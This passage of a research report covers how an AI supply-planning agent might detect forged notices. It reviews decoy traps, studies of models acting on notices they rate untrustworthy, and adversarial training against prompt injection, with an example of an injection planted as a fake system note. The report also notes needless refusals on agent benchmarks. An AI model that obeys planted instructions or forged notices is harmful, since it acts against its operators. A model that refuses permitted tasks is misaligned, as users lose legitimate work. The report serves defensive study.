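| MOM: motive, opportunity and means | Who gains if we believe this? Can he reach us, and what would he lose if we found out? | An adversary wants the parts delayed and may be able to break into the port's website. Discovery would cost him little. |
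| POP: past opposition practices | Has he done this before? If not, has something changed? | Forged notices at other ports would count heavily. |
| MOSES: manipulability of sources | Could he control the source? How close is the source to the facts? | Anyone with the website's password can edit the page. |
| EVE: evaluation of evidence | Does other evidence agree? Is something missing that ought to be there? | No contractor has announced the work, and ships are still moving. |

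IrregularChat Wiki's *Deception Detection*, an informal guide with no named author, applies MOM and POP to a source's capability and history of deception, then uses EVE to assess the information and look for independent corroboration. An office can answer the first three checklists before any notice appears. Those answers give an initial estimate of how likely a forgery is, which the office then revises using EVE.

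Motive is the weakest of these tests for a military office. Some adversary would like almost any of its shipments to be late, so checking for motive does little to separate forged notices from real ones. Manipulability is more useful because it varies widely between sources. A stranger can send an email in seconds but would find it hard to fake the sight of a working crane for an officer on the quay.

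The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a companion to the CIA's, has longer lists of questions for each kind of intelligence. For a human source, analysts ask whether the information is first-, second- or third-hand, how it has changed since collection, and whether a different kind of intelligence supports it. For an open source, they ask who published it and why, and who translated it.

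The agency recommends considering deception during these ordinary checks, rather than in a separate review at the end, and recording the results so that analysts don't forget an old doubt as newer reports arrive. Software can do both. The agency also warns that an analyst who works on one subject for years may miss a slow change. An agent that compared each notice only with the previous week's could miss it too, and an adversary could exploit this by altering the notices a little at a time.

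### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer also devised analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. It is a defence against confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports a favoured explanation and overlooking the rest. Versions differ slightly, but the steps are roughly these:

1. List every plausible explanation, including deception.
2. List the evidence, including things that one would expect to see but doesn't.
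3. Draw a matrix with a column for each explanation and a row for each item, and mark each item as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation.
4. Set aside items that fit every explanation equally well, since they can't help to choose between them. An item that does help is called diagnostic.
5. Prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence in its favour.
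6. Check whether the conclusion depends on one or two items, and what would follow if those were wrong.
7. Report the rejected explanations too, with the future events that would revive them.

Suppose the port's page lists the berth as closed, and the agent receives an email in the supplier's name with the same claim. The agent considers two explanations, a real closure and a forged notice. The notice fits both, and so does the email if whoever forged the notice could also have sent it. Neither item is diagnostic, however convincing they look together. The agent then checks ship-tracking data, as encouraged in step 2, and sees ships leaving the berth during the supposed closure. This is inconsistent with a closure but consistent with a forgery, so forgery has less evidence against it.

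The method reaches a sensible answer here, but it has three weaknesses that matter when somebody is trying to deceive. It ignores how common each explanation is. It treats the items one row at a time, which makes it easy to forget that two of them may come from the same source. Finally, a clever enough forger could have produced almost anything, so hardly any evidence counts against forgery, and choosing the least contradicted explanation may lead analysts to find deception too often. Replacing the marks with probabilities fixes the first two weaknesses and at least limits the third.

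### The closure notice in numbers

Suppose that in a given week the berth is closed with probability 0.02, open with a forged closure notice with probability 0.01, and open with no notice with probability 0.97. If the berth is closed, the port posts a notice with probability 0.9. In the forgery case, a notice is always on the page. This example omits honest mistakes by the port to keep the calculation short.

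When a notice appears, Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each explanation by the probability of seeing the notice under it:

- closed: 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018
- forged: 0.01 × 1 = 0.010
- open with no notice: 0.97 × 0 = 0

The probability of a closure is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.010), or about 64%. Each later item of evidence multiplies the two remaining numbers again.

| What the agent sees | Probability of seeing it if the berth is closed | Probability of seeing it if the notice is forged | Resulting probability of a closure |
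|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 2% |
| Closure notice | 0.9 | 1 | 64% |
| Matching email, if the forger has no influence over it | 0.8 | 0.05 | 97% |
| The same email, if the forger controls it | 0.8 | 0.9 | 62% |
| Ships leaving the berth, after the email the forger controls | 0.05 | 0.95 | 8% |

The email's wording is identical in both rows. A closure is almost certain if the supplier found out about it independently, but slightly less likely than before the email arrived if the forger wrote it. An email from an honest supplier who had only read the port's page would be nearly as misleading as a forged one, because he would write much the same thing whether or not the notice was true.

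Later evidence also does not fully correct a mistake about independence. If the office wrongly treats the email as independent and then sees the ships leave, its estimate falls from 97% to only 60%. If the forger can also fake ship positions, so that the feed shows an idle berth, the estimate stays at about 63%, assuming that an idle berth has a probability of 0.95 in a real closure and 0.9 under such a forgery.

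The starting probability of a forgery is mostly a guess, so the office should repeat the calculation with other values. Given the notice alone, a closure is 95% likely if the starting probability is 0.001 instead of 0.01, but only 26% likely if it is 0.05. Reading the notice more carefully won't show which value is right, so the office needs other evidence when the result varies this much.

How sure the agent should be before it acts depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose holding the parts when the berth is open does four times as much harm as sending the ship to a closed berth. The agent should then hold the ship only if the probability of a closure exceeds 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. The notice alone doesn't raise the probability that high, but the notice plus a supposedly independent email easily does, so the office's mistake about that email would delay the parts.

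Pareschi (2026), in *Analytic Abduction*, proposes a similar threshold for teams of people and AI systems. An adversary who can predict how an analyst will explain events can exploit the analyst's early commitment to one explanation. Below the threshold, Pareschi's system would report the competing explanations and the evidence that would decide between them. The idea is based on worked examples in epidemiology and cyber security, and the system can consider only explanations built from a supplied library of factors. For the supply-planning agent, such a report might read "closure or forgery, and a look at the berth would settle it", which is more useful to an officer than 62% alone.

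### How well the method works for people

ACH appears in official American and British guidance, but few people have tested it properly. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports one of the better experiments, with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half of them used ACH after a half-day of training, while the rest had no training and worked however they liked.

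The analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as a language, were in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe had a probability of 46% and the next most likely 31%. Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH chose correctly. In the other group, the researchers could score 24 analysts' choices, and eight were correct.

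ACH did change how the analysts worked. Twenty of those who used it considered which evidence was diagnostic, compared with eight in the untrained group, and 15 checked how far their conclusion depended on particular items, compared with one. But only three used the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 of the untrained analysts. Only five based their choice on inconsistent evidence alone, as the method requires, and only one applied the scoring rule consistently. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) examined the same analysts' probability estimates in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* and found that the ACH group's were less coherent and marginally less accurate than the untrained group's.

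Other tests also give ACH little support. Whitesmith (2019) found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. An earlier experiment with only 24 participants, which Dhami and colleagues review, found that ACH reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of analysis, but not among experienced analysts.

None of this is quite a test of detecting deception. In the tribe exercise, the captured man had taken a truth serum, so the analysts could assume everything he told them was accurate. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) came closer by varying the reliability of the sources and the credibility of the information. Even then, the probability judgments of people who used ACH were no more coherent than those of people who used no technique.

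Some of these failures should matter less for an agent, because a program applies its scoring rule consistently and includes the base rate every time if someone has written it in. But a rule that counts inconsistencies would leave out the base rate even if a machine applied it without error. An office would do better to keep Heuer's first two steps, which make the analyst write down the rival explanations and the missing evidence, and replace the rest with software that does the arithmetic.

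### Spotting a lie by reading it

People are poor at judging whether a message is deceptive from how it looks. Their accuracy in controlled studies is about 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Instruments haven't helped much either. A National Academies volume describes a review of two dozen voice-stress analysis studies, spanning 30 years, that found the technology did no better than chance.

Language models detect lies almost exactly as accurately as people do. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested four models on 700 statements, about half of them lies, from hotel reviews, court trials, interviews with students who denied cheating, and descriptions of friends. Each model judged every statement under each of seven psychological theories of deception, once with only a summary of the theory and once with relevant passages from its main texts as well. Across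 all 39,200 judgments, the models were right 54.6% of the time without the passages and 54.5% with them.

The choice of theory barely affected accuracy, which ranged from 50.9% to 58.8%, but it had a large effect on how suspicious the models were. Under truth-default theory, which holds that people are mostly honest and mostly believe one another, the models judged 88.1% of statements to be true. Under the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people offer details that someone could check, they judged only 32.2% to be true. The theories mostly gave the models a default answer for when they couldn't tell. Adding "be suspicious of deceptive messages" to an agent's instructions may similarly make it catch more lies and reject more true messages.

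Earlier results looked better on some kinds of text. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a few labelled examples, and it was right about 80% of the time on transcripts from real trials. It scored 75% on hotel reviews and 56% on statements about people the speaker liked or disliked. The trial result needs some caution because statements were labelled as lies based on a guilty verdict, so a model could do well by recognising what convicted defendants tend to talk about. Two models given the trial videos without a transcript scored 51% and 52%.

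In all these tests, the judge had to decide from the statement alone, without investigating. Markowitz and Levine point out that the two best ways to catch a liar are evidence and confessions, and that their test ruled out both. An agent with a search tool is better placed, if it uses it. If the forged closure notice copies a genuine one and changes only the date, its wording won't reveal the forgery. The agent can still work out what else would be true if the berth were closed, and search for signs of it.

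### Structured techniques and language models

Models are better at listing possible explanations than at detecting lies. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took 988 cases from research papers, company filings, reports on computer failures and accident investigations. They removed the conclusions and asked 15 models for hypotheses worth investigating. Each model answered once directly and once with a library of 12 structured analytic techniques to choose from, including ACH. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers converted its verdicts into chess-style ratings. Human experts who judged a sample of the pairs ranked the models in nearly the same order.

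The techniques helped some models and harmed others. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, gained 88 points, while Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost nearly 60. For scale, the best and worst models were about 360 points apart when they answered directly. A model's strength did not predict whether the techniques would help it.

The results differed by field. Most of Opus's loss came from the scientific cases, which asked for a single hypothesis, and it lost only nine points on accident investigations. Twelve of the 15 models did better on accident investigations with the techniques than without them. Those cases are the most similar to a logistics office's task of working out why a port's notice doesn't match its ship traffic, so there is some reason to let an agent use the techniques there. But the models chose their own techniques, so the results are weak evidence about ACH in particular,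 and nobody had planted false evidence in the files.

Zhong and colleagues saw in the logs that some models worked out several good explanations and then left most of them out of the final answer. This failure would be serious in an investigation of deception. If an agent considers forgery but thinks a closure more likely and reports only the closure, the officer who reads the report won't know to check for forgery. An operator can guard against this by having software save the list of explanations and show it with the recommendation.

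### What decoys cost an agent

The tests above measure judgments about statements or files. *AgentLSD* measures how an agent handles deceptive evidence in the middle of a job. In its capture-the-flag exercises, the agent has to exploit a security flaw in a small website to find a hidden string, called the flag. The researchers wrote 11 new exercises so that no model could have read the solutions, and gave each agent 30 minutes per attempt.

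They first ran six models with no traps. With five attempts at each exercise, the agents found 41% of the flags. GPT-5 found 32 of 55, the open model Gemma-4 31B found 28, and the weakest, Mistral Small 4, found 14. No model solved every exercise. This baseline matters because traps can't lower an agent's score on exercises it can't solve without them.

The researchers then tested four of the models with traps and reported results for the five exercises that the models had solved most often. Each attempt included one of 14 traps, placed in the text or code of the web pages. Some traps pointed to a fake administrator login page or a tempting backup file. Others displayed a false format for the flag or an official-looking hint. Three open models faced all 14 traps, but GPT-5 faced only the five that had reduced those models' performance the most, because it was expensive to run.

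The most common effect of the traps was wasted work. Agents that still found the flag typically took about 20 more turns (calls to the model) and used about 2,000 more reasoning tokens. Without traps, a successful attempt usually took 10 to 30 turns. On one exercise, a page that falsely confirmed a result added 39 turns to the roughly ten Gemma had needed without it, although Gemma still found the flag every time.

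The effect on success varied more. Gemma lost almost none of its successes. GPT-OSS 120B typically lost between half and two-thirds of its successes to the most damaging traps, which redirected it to a false goal or offered bait to explore. GPT-5 also lost some. DeepSeek-V4 Flash's losses fell in between overall, but on one exercise that it had solved in all five clean attempts, two of the traps reduced its successes to two.

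Following a decoy did not doom an attempt:

| Model | Attempts with a trap in which it followed a decoy | Success when it followed one | Success when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 57% | 87% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% |

DeepSeek followed decoys most often but did just as well afterwards. DeepSeek and Gemma each took about four steps to move on from a decoy, while GPT-OSS took about 14. The researchers conclude that robustness depends more on abandoning a decoy quickly than on avoiding it. That seems plausible, though an agent may also be more likely to try a decoy when it is already stuck, which would explain part of the gap for GPT-OSS.

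These agents had a great advantage over the supply-planning agent because they could submit a suspected flag to a checking service and learn at once whether it was right. A false flag could waste their time but could not pass as a success. A logistics office has no such service for closure notices unless it sets one up, for instance by arranging for someone at the terminal to confirm them by telephone.

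The conditions were mild in other ways. The traps were fixed in advance and the same for every model. An adversary who revised them after watching a copy of the agent would probably do better. On the other hand, nobody had told the agents to expect deception. The researchers also did not test harmless additions to the pages, so a little of the extra work may come from longer pages rather than deception. With five attempts per combination and no tests of statistical significance, small differences between models mean little. GPT-5 is well behind the best current models.

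### Rare attacks and false alarms

An office could also run a detector over everything the agent reads. Suppose that one document in 10,000 is hostile, and that the detector flags 99% of hostile documents and 1% of honest ones. The probability that a flagged document is hostile is

(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01), or about 1%.

If the agent reads 10,000 documents a day, the staff will get about one correct alarm and 100 false ones daily, and after a week few people would still read the alarms carefully.

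The detector in this example is far better than anything in the lie-detection studies. If a judge is right 54% of the time on both lies and truths, its flag multiplies the odds of deception by only 54/46, or about 1.2. If one document in 10,000 is hostile, a flagged document has about a 1.2 in 10,000 chance of being hostile.

Catching more of the hostile documents hardly helps. Even if a detector caught all of them, only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% raises that figure to 9%. Adding a second detector as good as the original, and acting only when both raise an alarm, raises it to about 50%. That holds only if the two make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they are built on the same model.

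The easiest improvement is to check fewer documents. Most of what the agent reads could not lead to any of the harmful actions on the office's list. Suppose one in 50 of the few documents that would delay or divert an urgent shipment is hostile, since these are the ones an adversary would bother to forge. About two-thirds of the original detector's alarms would then be correct.

### The cost of suspicion

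An agent can also err by dismissing true evidence as deception. The Belgians who mistook the real German attack plans for a trick were right that the Germans were unlikely to be so careless, but they also needed to weigh that against how likely the Germans were to stage a forced landing and have the passengers try to burn the papers. Someone determined to believe in the trick could reply that a thorough deceiver would stage exactly that, but this reasoning makes a suspicion of deception impossible to refute.

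The Defense Intelligence Agency describes a more ordinary version of the same error, in which an analyst may dismiss critical information because its source has poor access or a bad record. Structured methods do not always prevent such errors, and some critics of these methods argue that training people against one bias can push them into the opposite one.

In the port example, the figures used earlier give 18 genuine closure notices and ten forged ones over a thousand weeks. An agent that believes every notice would delay the parts needlessly ten times, while one that dismisses every notice would send a ship to a closed berth 18 times. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, believing every notice is better. If a needless delay is four times as harmful as sending a ship to a closed berth, dismissing every notice is better, because the total harm is 18 units rather than 40. The office could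 avoid both mistakes by telephoning the terminal about every notice, which would take 28 calls in about 19 years.

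## Warning and training the agent

An office that can't check every notice wants its agent to be wary of the deceptive ones. Armed forces and governments try to make people wary by briefing them on likely tricks, training their judgment and letting them practise on harmless examples. Developers use similar methods on language models. These methods depend on the recipient not acting on messages it distrusts, but language models often act on messages they have just rated untrustworthy. A defence that only makes an agent more sceptical may therefore barely change what it does.

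### Preparing people

A threat briefing describes what an adversary is likely to try. On 3 February 2022, US officials announced that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners, as a pretext for invasion. This gave the public a reason to doubt such a film before seeing one. Nobody can say how much the announcement achieved, because there was no comparison group.

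Davitch also wants forces to practise, with red teams feeding false information to a unit during a 48-hour readiness exercise. Assessors would judge separately whether analysts recognised the false information, whether commanders weighed the evidence properly, and whether the right order went out on time. An early measure of progress would be whether 95% of personnel had completed the training, but this would not show whether they could resist deception.

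Debiasing training teaches people to notice common errors in their own judgment. Davitch recommends the work of Welton Chang and colleagues, who studied a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Training that took less than an hour made forecasters 6–11% more accurate than untrained ones, and the benefit lasted through the tournament year. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tested a training game built for a US intelligence research programme. The game reduced the biases it covered by about 32% immediately and about 24% at least two months later. Neither study had an adversary trying to mislead the participants.

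Inoculation targets manipulation more directly. The defender warns that misleading claims are coming, shows a weakened example, and refutes it. For the port, the defender might warn that people forge closure notices to delay ships, show an emergency crane repair notice that names no contractor, and explain that real repairs have a contractor and two weeks' notice. Inoculation against misinformation is also called prebunking.

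Inoculation works modestly on people. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (Banas and Rains, 2010) found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations compared with no treatment, which means the average inoculated person resists persuasion better than about two-thirds of uninoculated people. In a large test on YouTube by Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022), people shown a short inoculation video as an advert were about 5% better at recognising a manipulation technique within the next day. Maertens and colleagues (2021) found that the effect of an inoculation game lasted three months if they kept retesting the players, but faded within two months if they didn't.

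Some of the benefit may come from general suspicion. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of inoculation games and found that players became more likely to call any headline false, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Pennycook and colleagues (2024) found that inoculation improved this ability only when combined with a prompt to think about accuracy. An agent's resistance to forgeries could also reflect general suspicion, since an agent that refused everything would never accept a forgery.

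### Distrusting a notice and acting on it anyway

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that distrusts a notice will refuse to act on it. They had language models write 196 false notices from fictional organisations, each with a harmless genuine counterpart. Of the false notices, 79 asked for passwords, codes or money. The other 117 were about logistics, such as a changed schedule, location or procedure.

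A model read a notice and rated its credibility from 1 to 7. In the same conversation, the user then asked it to take the action the notice called for. The model could use simulated tools to submit a web form, send a payment, message people or add a calendar event. An action counted as harmful if the model made a complete tool call that included the damaging details. Some trials left out the rating, and others began with a short warning about fraud.

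| Model | Harmful actions, no rating | Harmful actions, rating first | Harmful actions on notices rated 3 or lower | Harmful actions, warning and rating | Genuine actions, rating first | Genuine actions, warning and rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
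| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

The fourth column shows the belief–action gap, in which a model rates a message untrustworthy and then acts on it. Four of the five models were more likely to act on notices they rated more trustworthy, but a low rating did not reliably stop them from acting.

The logistics notices are the most relevant to the supply-planning agent, and the models handled them worst. Gemini refused every request involving credentials or payments, yet carried out 48% of the logistics requests after giving those notices an average rating of 1.7. The other four models carried out 93–99%. Requests to reschedule something look routine, unlike requests for a one-time code, which look dangerous whoever sends them.

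Asking for a rating made the models more careful. When they weren't asked, harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points, so a test that asks for ratings may make an agent look safer than it will be in use. An operator could easily add the question as a defence, but the port agent would benefit less than average, because leaving the question out raised harmful actions by only 7 points for logistics, compared with 27 for credentials and payments.

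The gap also appeared when the researchers tested 104 false claims from fact-checking archives and 100 fraudulent text messages, rather than invented notices. The four open models acted on 65–99% of the items they had rated 3 or lower. Gemini acted on 45% of the false claims but only 5% of the text messages, which fits its caution about obvious scams.

### What a low rating means

In the U.S. Army's "see, think, do" model, deception gets a target to act by making them believe a story. Deception planners worry about an enemy who believes the story but does nothing, and have little reason to plan for one who acts on it without believing it. Briefings and checklists for defenders also rely on this link between belief and action, because they protect people by making them doubt.

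To test that link, Kanaan and colleagues added signs of a scam, such as spelling mistakes and urgent capitals, to 395 of the notices and real attacks without changing their claims or requests. The average rating fell by almost one point, but the rate of harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. When models rated an altered message 1 or 2, they still acted on it 65% of the time.

Changing the user's request had a much larger effect. In another version, the user forwarded the message with the necessary details and asked the model to handle it as it thought best. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level, and on messages rated 3 or lower they fell from 67% to 27%. Gemini's overall rate fell from 28% to 1%. Genuine actions also fell by a similar proportion.

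These results suggest that much of the gap comes from deference to the user. A model may treat an explicit request as a sign that the user has accepted the risk, much as a clerk might think an invoice looks odd but pay it because the manager said to. The supply-planning agent falls between the two versions of the test, because nobody asks it to hold a particular ship, but it has standing instructions to respond to port closures.

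Kanaan and colleagues define credibility as a rating the model expresses, not an internal belief. The model produces the rating and the tool call as text in answer to separate questions, and the experiment shows that the rating is an unreliable guide to the tool call. It can't show whether the model has anything like a belief behind both answers, so it doesn't show that a model believed a notice was false and went ahead regardless. In either case, a defender can't treat the agent's stated doubts as a safeguard.

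It is less clear how far the figures apply to the best current agents. Four of the five models have between 8 and 27 billion parameters, and the fifth, Gemini-3.6-Flash, did much better. Each model gave one response per notice in each condition. The researchers also didn't separate silent actions from those that came with a warning to the user, and a warning could matter a lot if the user reads it in time.

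The models also had no way to look anything up, and they could not have disproved some of the logistics notices from the information they were given. In Bronder's experiment with planted colour codes, whenever the model had a lookup tool, it used it and got the right answer. An agent that can check the berth might therefore do better than these models, though it would still have to check before acting.

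### Warnings and worked examples

The study's 44-word warning described urgent deadlines, account verification and fee payments as common means of fraud, and told the model to verify such claims through an independent official channel before acting. Compared with an unrelated message, it reduced harmful actions by 8–21 percentage points on four models but had little effect on Qwen3-14B.

The warning cut Gemini's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also cut its genuine ones from 89% to 48%. Part of the drop in genuine actions may come from the set-up. The warning included advice to verify, but none of the four tools could verify anything, so a model that followed the advice strictly could only decline.

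Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common forgeries are. Suppose an agent handles 5,000 requests based on notices, and one notice in 50 is forged. The warning would prevent Gemini from taking 22 harmful actions among the 100 forged cases, but would also stop about 2,009 useful actions among the 4,900 genuine ones. It would be worthwhile only if a harmful action did at least 91 times as much damage as missing a useful one. For Gemma-2-27B, which lost far fewer genuine actions, the figure is about 17. The warning is more worthwhile when the agent can refer doubtful cases to a person who is available to answer, because the agent then loses less each time.

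The researchers also tried two fuller inoculation messages of about 200 words, each with a warning, a generated example and a refutation. One used examples in the style of news reports, and the other used notices like those in the attacks. Neither worked better than the plain warning on any model. All three messages improved how well the models' ratings separated false notices from genuine ones, even for Qwen3-14B, whose actions barely changed.

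An earlier, smaller experiment by the same group had mixed results. On 20 notices, a warning with one worked example reduced Gemma-2-27B's harmful actions to 23%, compared with 44% for the warning alone. The plain warning worked better on Llama-3.1-8B, with 20% harmful actions compared with 32% when the example was added. The example also resembled one of the test notices, although no model had acted on that notice even without a warning. A plain warning is the sensible starting point, but an office should test it on its own agent and count how many legitimate actions the agent stops taking.

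### Training on false notices

Training can change a model's behaviour without adding a warning to every task. Kanaan and colleagues trained two models on 249 false notices and 249 genuine ones. The correct reply was to take no action if the notice was false and to do as the user asked if it was genuine. A comparison group had the same amount of training on genuine notices only. The researchers then tested the models on the 204 real attacks and on 203 genuine requests.

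| Model and test | Harmful actions, no extra training | Harmful actions, trained on genuine notices only | Harmful actions, trained on both | Genuine actions, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 78% | 97% | 27% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92% | 98% | 71% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 87% | 99% | 16% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 94% | 99% | 44% | 99% |

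Training on both kinds of notice worked much better than any warning, but it protected the models less when they weren't asked for a rating. Without a rating, Llama's results varied so much across three training runs that the researchers couldn't rule out that the training had no effect compared with the genuine-only group. With a rating first, adding an inoculation message to the trained models cut harmful actions to 13% for Llama and 7% for Gemma. It also lowered genuine actions to 76% and 72%, and the researchers advise against the combination.

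In the comparison group, training on honest requests alone made both models more willing to carry out harmful ones. This is a risk for any office that wants to customise an agent. For example, a logistics office could make its agent easier to deceive by training it on past orders, nearly all of which were genuine.

The models may also have learned to detect urgency rather than falsehood. In one training pair, the false notice announces that a university is closing for two weeks and sets a deadline of 5 PM that day for financial aid forms. Its genuine counterpart invites students to register for a volunteer fair. A model could tell these apart by urgency alone. Universities and ports sometimes close at short notice, and a model that had learned to refuse alarming announcements would refuse the genuine notices too. A harder test would use genuine notices that are as alarming as the forged ones.

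Other researchers have proposed this kind of training on a larger scale, modelled on vaccination. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza et al., 2025) suggests regularly including a small, separately stored set of falsehoods in a model's training, each explicitly labelled as false. *Large Language Models Need Immunisation to Protect against Misinformation* (van der Linden and Kyrychenko, 2026) makes a similar case for medicine. The idea is plausible for claims that stay false, such as a myth about vaccines. It is less suited to claims about a berth, because "the berth is closed" may be false this week and true next week. The training would have to teach the model when to check such a claim, since always rejecting it would be a mistake.

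### Training against prompt injection

Developers have done far more to train models against instructions hidden in outside text. They call this adversarial training when the attacks used in training are improved against the model as it learns. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, describe an open version in enough detail to follow:

1. Take an ordinary request with some accompanying data, and plant an unrelated instruction in the data.
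2. Have an attacker model propose eight rewordings of the planted instruction.
3. Run the model being trained on each version, and have a third model score how far it obeyed.
4. Keep the best rewording and repeat for 30 rounds, which makes 240 attempts.
5. Train the model to prefer the answer it would have given without the planted text over the answer that obeys it.

In one example, the task is to write a program that finds prime numbers. The planted text is an instruction, disguised as a system note, to produce an anagram of "fire" as a final validation step.

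The last step needs a rule for how far training may move the model. An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, kept the new model close to the original one, to avoid damaging its ordinary abilities. But it compared the two on inputs that contained the planted text, where the original model was easy to hijack. *SecPO* compares the new model with the original model's behaviour on clean inputs instead. The quantity that training minimises is

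−log σ( β log [*P*(good answer | planted) / *P*₀(good answer | clean)] − β log [*P*(bad answer | planted) / *P*₀(bad answer | clean)] )

*P* is the probability under the new model and *P*₀ is the probability under the original. "Planted" and "clean" refer to the input with and without the injection. The constant β sets how strongly the comparison counts, and the function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the new model favours the good answer more strongly despite the injection.

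The researchers tested Qwen3.6-27B with three attack methods that they hadn't used in training. The attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time on average, compared with 92.6% for Meta-SecAlign. Average performance on six ordinary benchmarks didn't fall. The stronger training examples and the new formula both helped. For one of the attacks, the stronger examples alone reduced success from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the new formula reduced it to 13.3%.

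The protection also carried over to other settings. The training data had no multi-step agent tasks, yet the model resisted injections much better while using tools. It even resisted instructions written onto images, although all its training attacks were text. *ToolHazard* (2026) found similar carryover with a smaller model. Training on three styles of injection protected it against three others almost as well as training on all six, though the researchers haven't yet tested it on real-world attacks.

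OpenAI trains its commercial models in a comparable way with GPT-Red, an attacker model it keeps for internal use. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5, and the company then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weaker at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and at attacks hidden in images. Training against it may therefore protect models less well against those attacks.

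OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injections resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means about 18 times fewer successful attacks. That test used GPT-Red, the same kind of attacker as in training. The improvement was much smaller on 1,810 attacks collected by an outside company, Gray Swan, where the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5%. If the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt fell from about 2.1% to 0.6%, a factor of roughly three and a half.

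Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train Claude, placing injections in simulated web pages and rewarding the model for identifying and refusing them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Published figures for Claude often measure the combined effect of this training and other defences. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without added safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against the next model in 129 scenarios, but given the effect of safeguards, this result doesn't show what training achieved alone.

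A model can also become too careful. Chen and colleagues found that Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the tasks on one agent benchmark, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5, partly because of needless refusals. The model they trained completed 71.7%, the same as before training.

The attacks that still worked on it looked less like orders. In one, a user asked the model to repair a software environment, and a project file listed some unrelated code as a requirement for passing the tests. The model made the repair but also wrote and ran that code, which used an outdated and weak security function. Of 140 successful attacks on one benchmark, the agent still completed the user's task in 75, so a user who looked only at the result might not notice anything wrong.

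Chen and colleagues expect adversaries to drop the instruction altogether and plant false information instead, such as a bug report that leads an agent to download a harmful package. Their training method doesn't readily extend to such cases. It relies on knowing the right response to a planted instruction, which is whatever the model would have done without it. The right response to a closure notice depends on whether the notice is real, so an agent trained to behave as if it weren't there would ignore real closures as well as forged ones.

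### Updating a model and training a force

A developer can train one model and send the result to every user, and the model's training doesn't fade between updates. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* described an automated search meant to find ways to hijack the company's browser agent before criminals found them. CIOL's *How ChatGPT Atlas Is Being Hardened Against Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the company also sent users a newly trained version of the agent. By contrast, Davitch's plan for the US armed forces would take 36 months, and some of the people it trained would have left or forgotten the lessons by the end.

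But unlike people, a deployed model normally doesn't learn between rounds of training. A planner who catches a forged closure notice will be suspicious of the next one and will probably tell colleagues about the first. The supply-planning agent may see the same forgery the next day with no memory of having seen it before. Its developer might include such forgeries in a later update, but only if somebody reports them, and a developer with millions of users has little reason to train a model on how one port operates.

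The office can fill some of that gap by adding Monday's forgery to the agent's standing instructions, which, unlike a briefing, the agent will see every time it starts a task. A person should write the addition, because an adversary who could get text into those instructions could direct the agent without forging notices. The addition should also name the action and the check, such as asking the duty officer to telephone the terminal before the agent holds an urgent shipment, because a general call for scepticism might only lower the agent's ratings.

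The office should retest the instruction whenever the developer changes the model. The same 44-word warning had almost no effect on Qwen3-14B but nearly halved the genuine work that Gemini-3.6-Flash would do.

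## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Some deceptions will fool even a trained and warned agent, just as some fool trained officers. Security services limit the harm a deceived or disloyal employee can cause by restricting what any one person can learn or do. Such restrictions suit AI agents well because ordinary software can enforce them even when the agent suspects nothing. Two-person control, which requires two people to authorize a sensitive action, is the hardest to transfer because two copies of a model often make the same mistake, and people reviewing an agent's actions often approve dangerous ones.

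### Security practices and their software forms

Under the need-to-know rule, people see a secret only if their job requires it, however senior or trusted they are. Compartmentation extends this rule to a whole organisation by dividing its people and information so that each group knows little about the others. Many resistance networks in occupied Europe worked in small cells during the Second World War, so that a captured member could betray only a few others.

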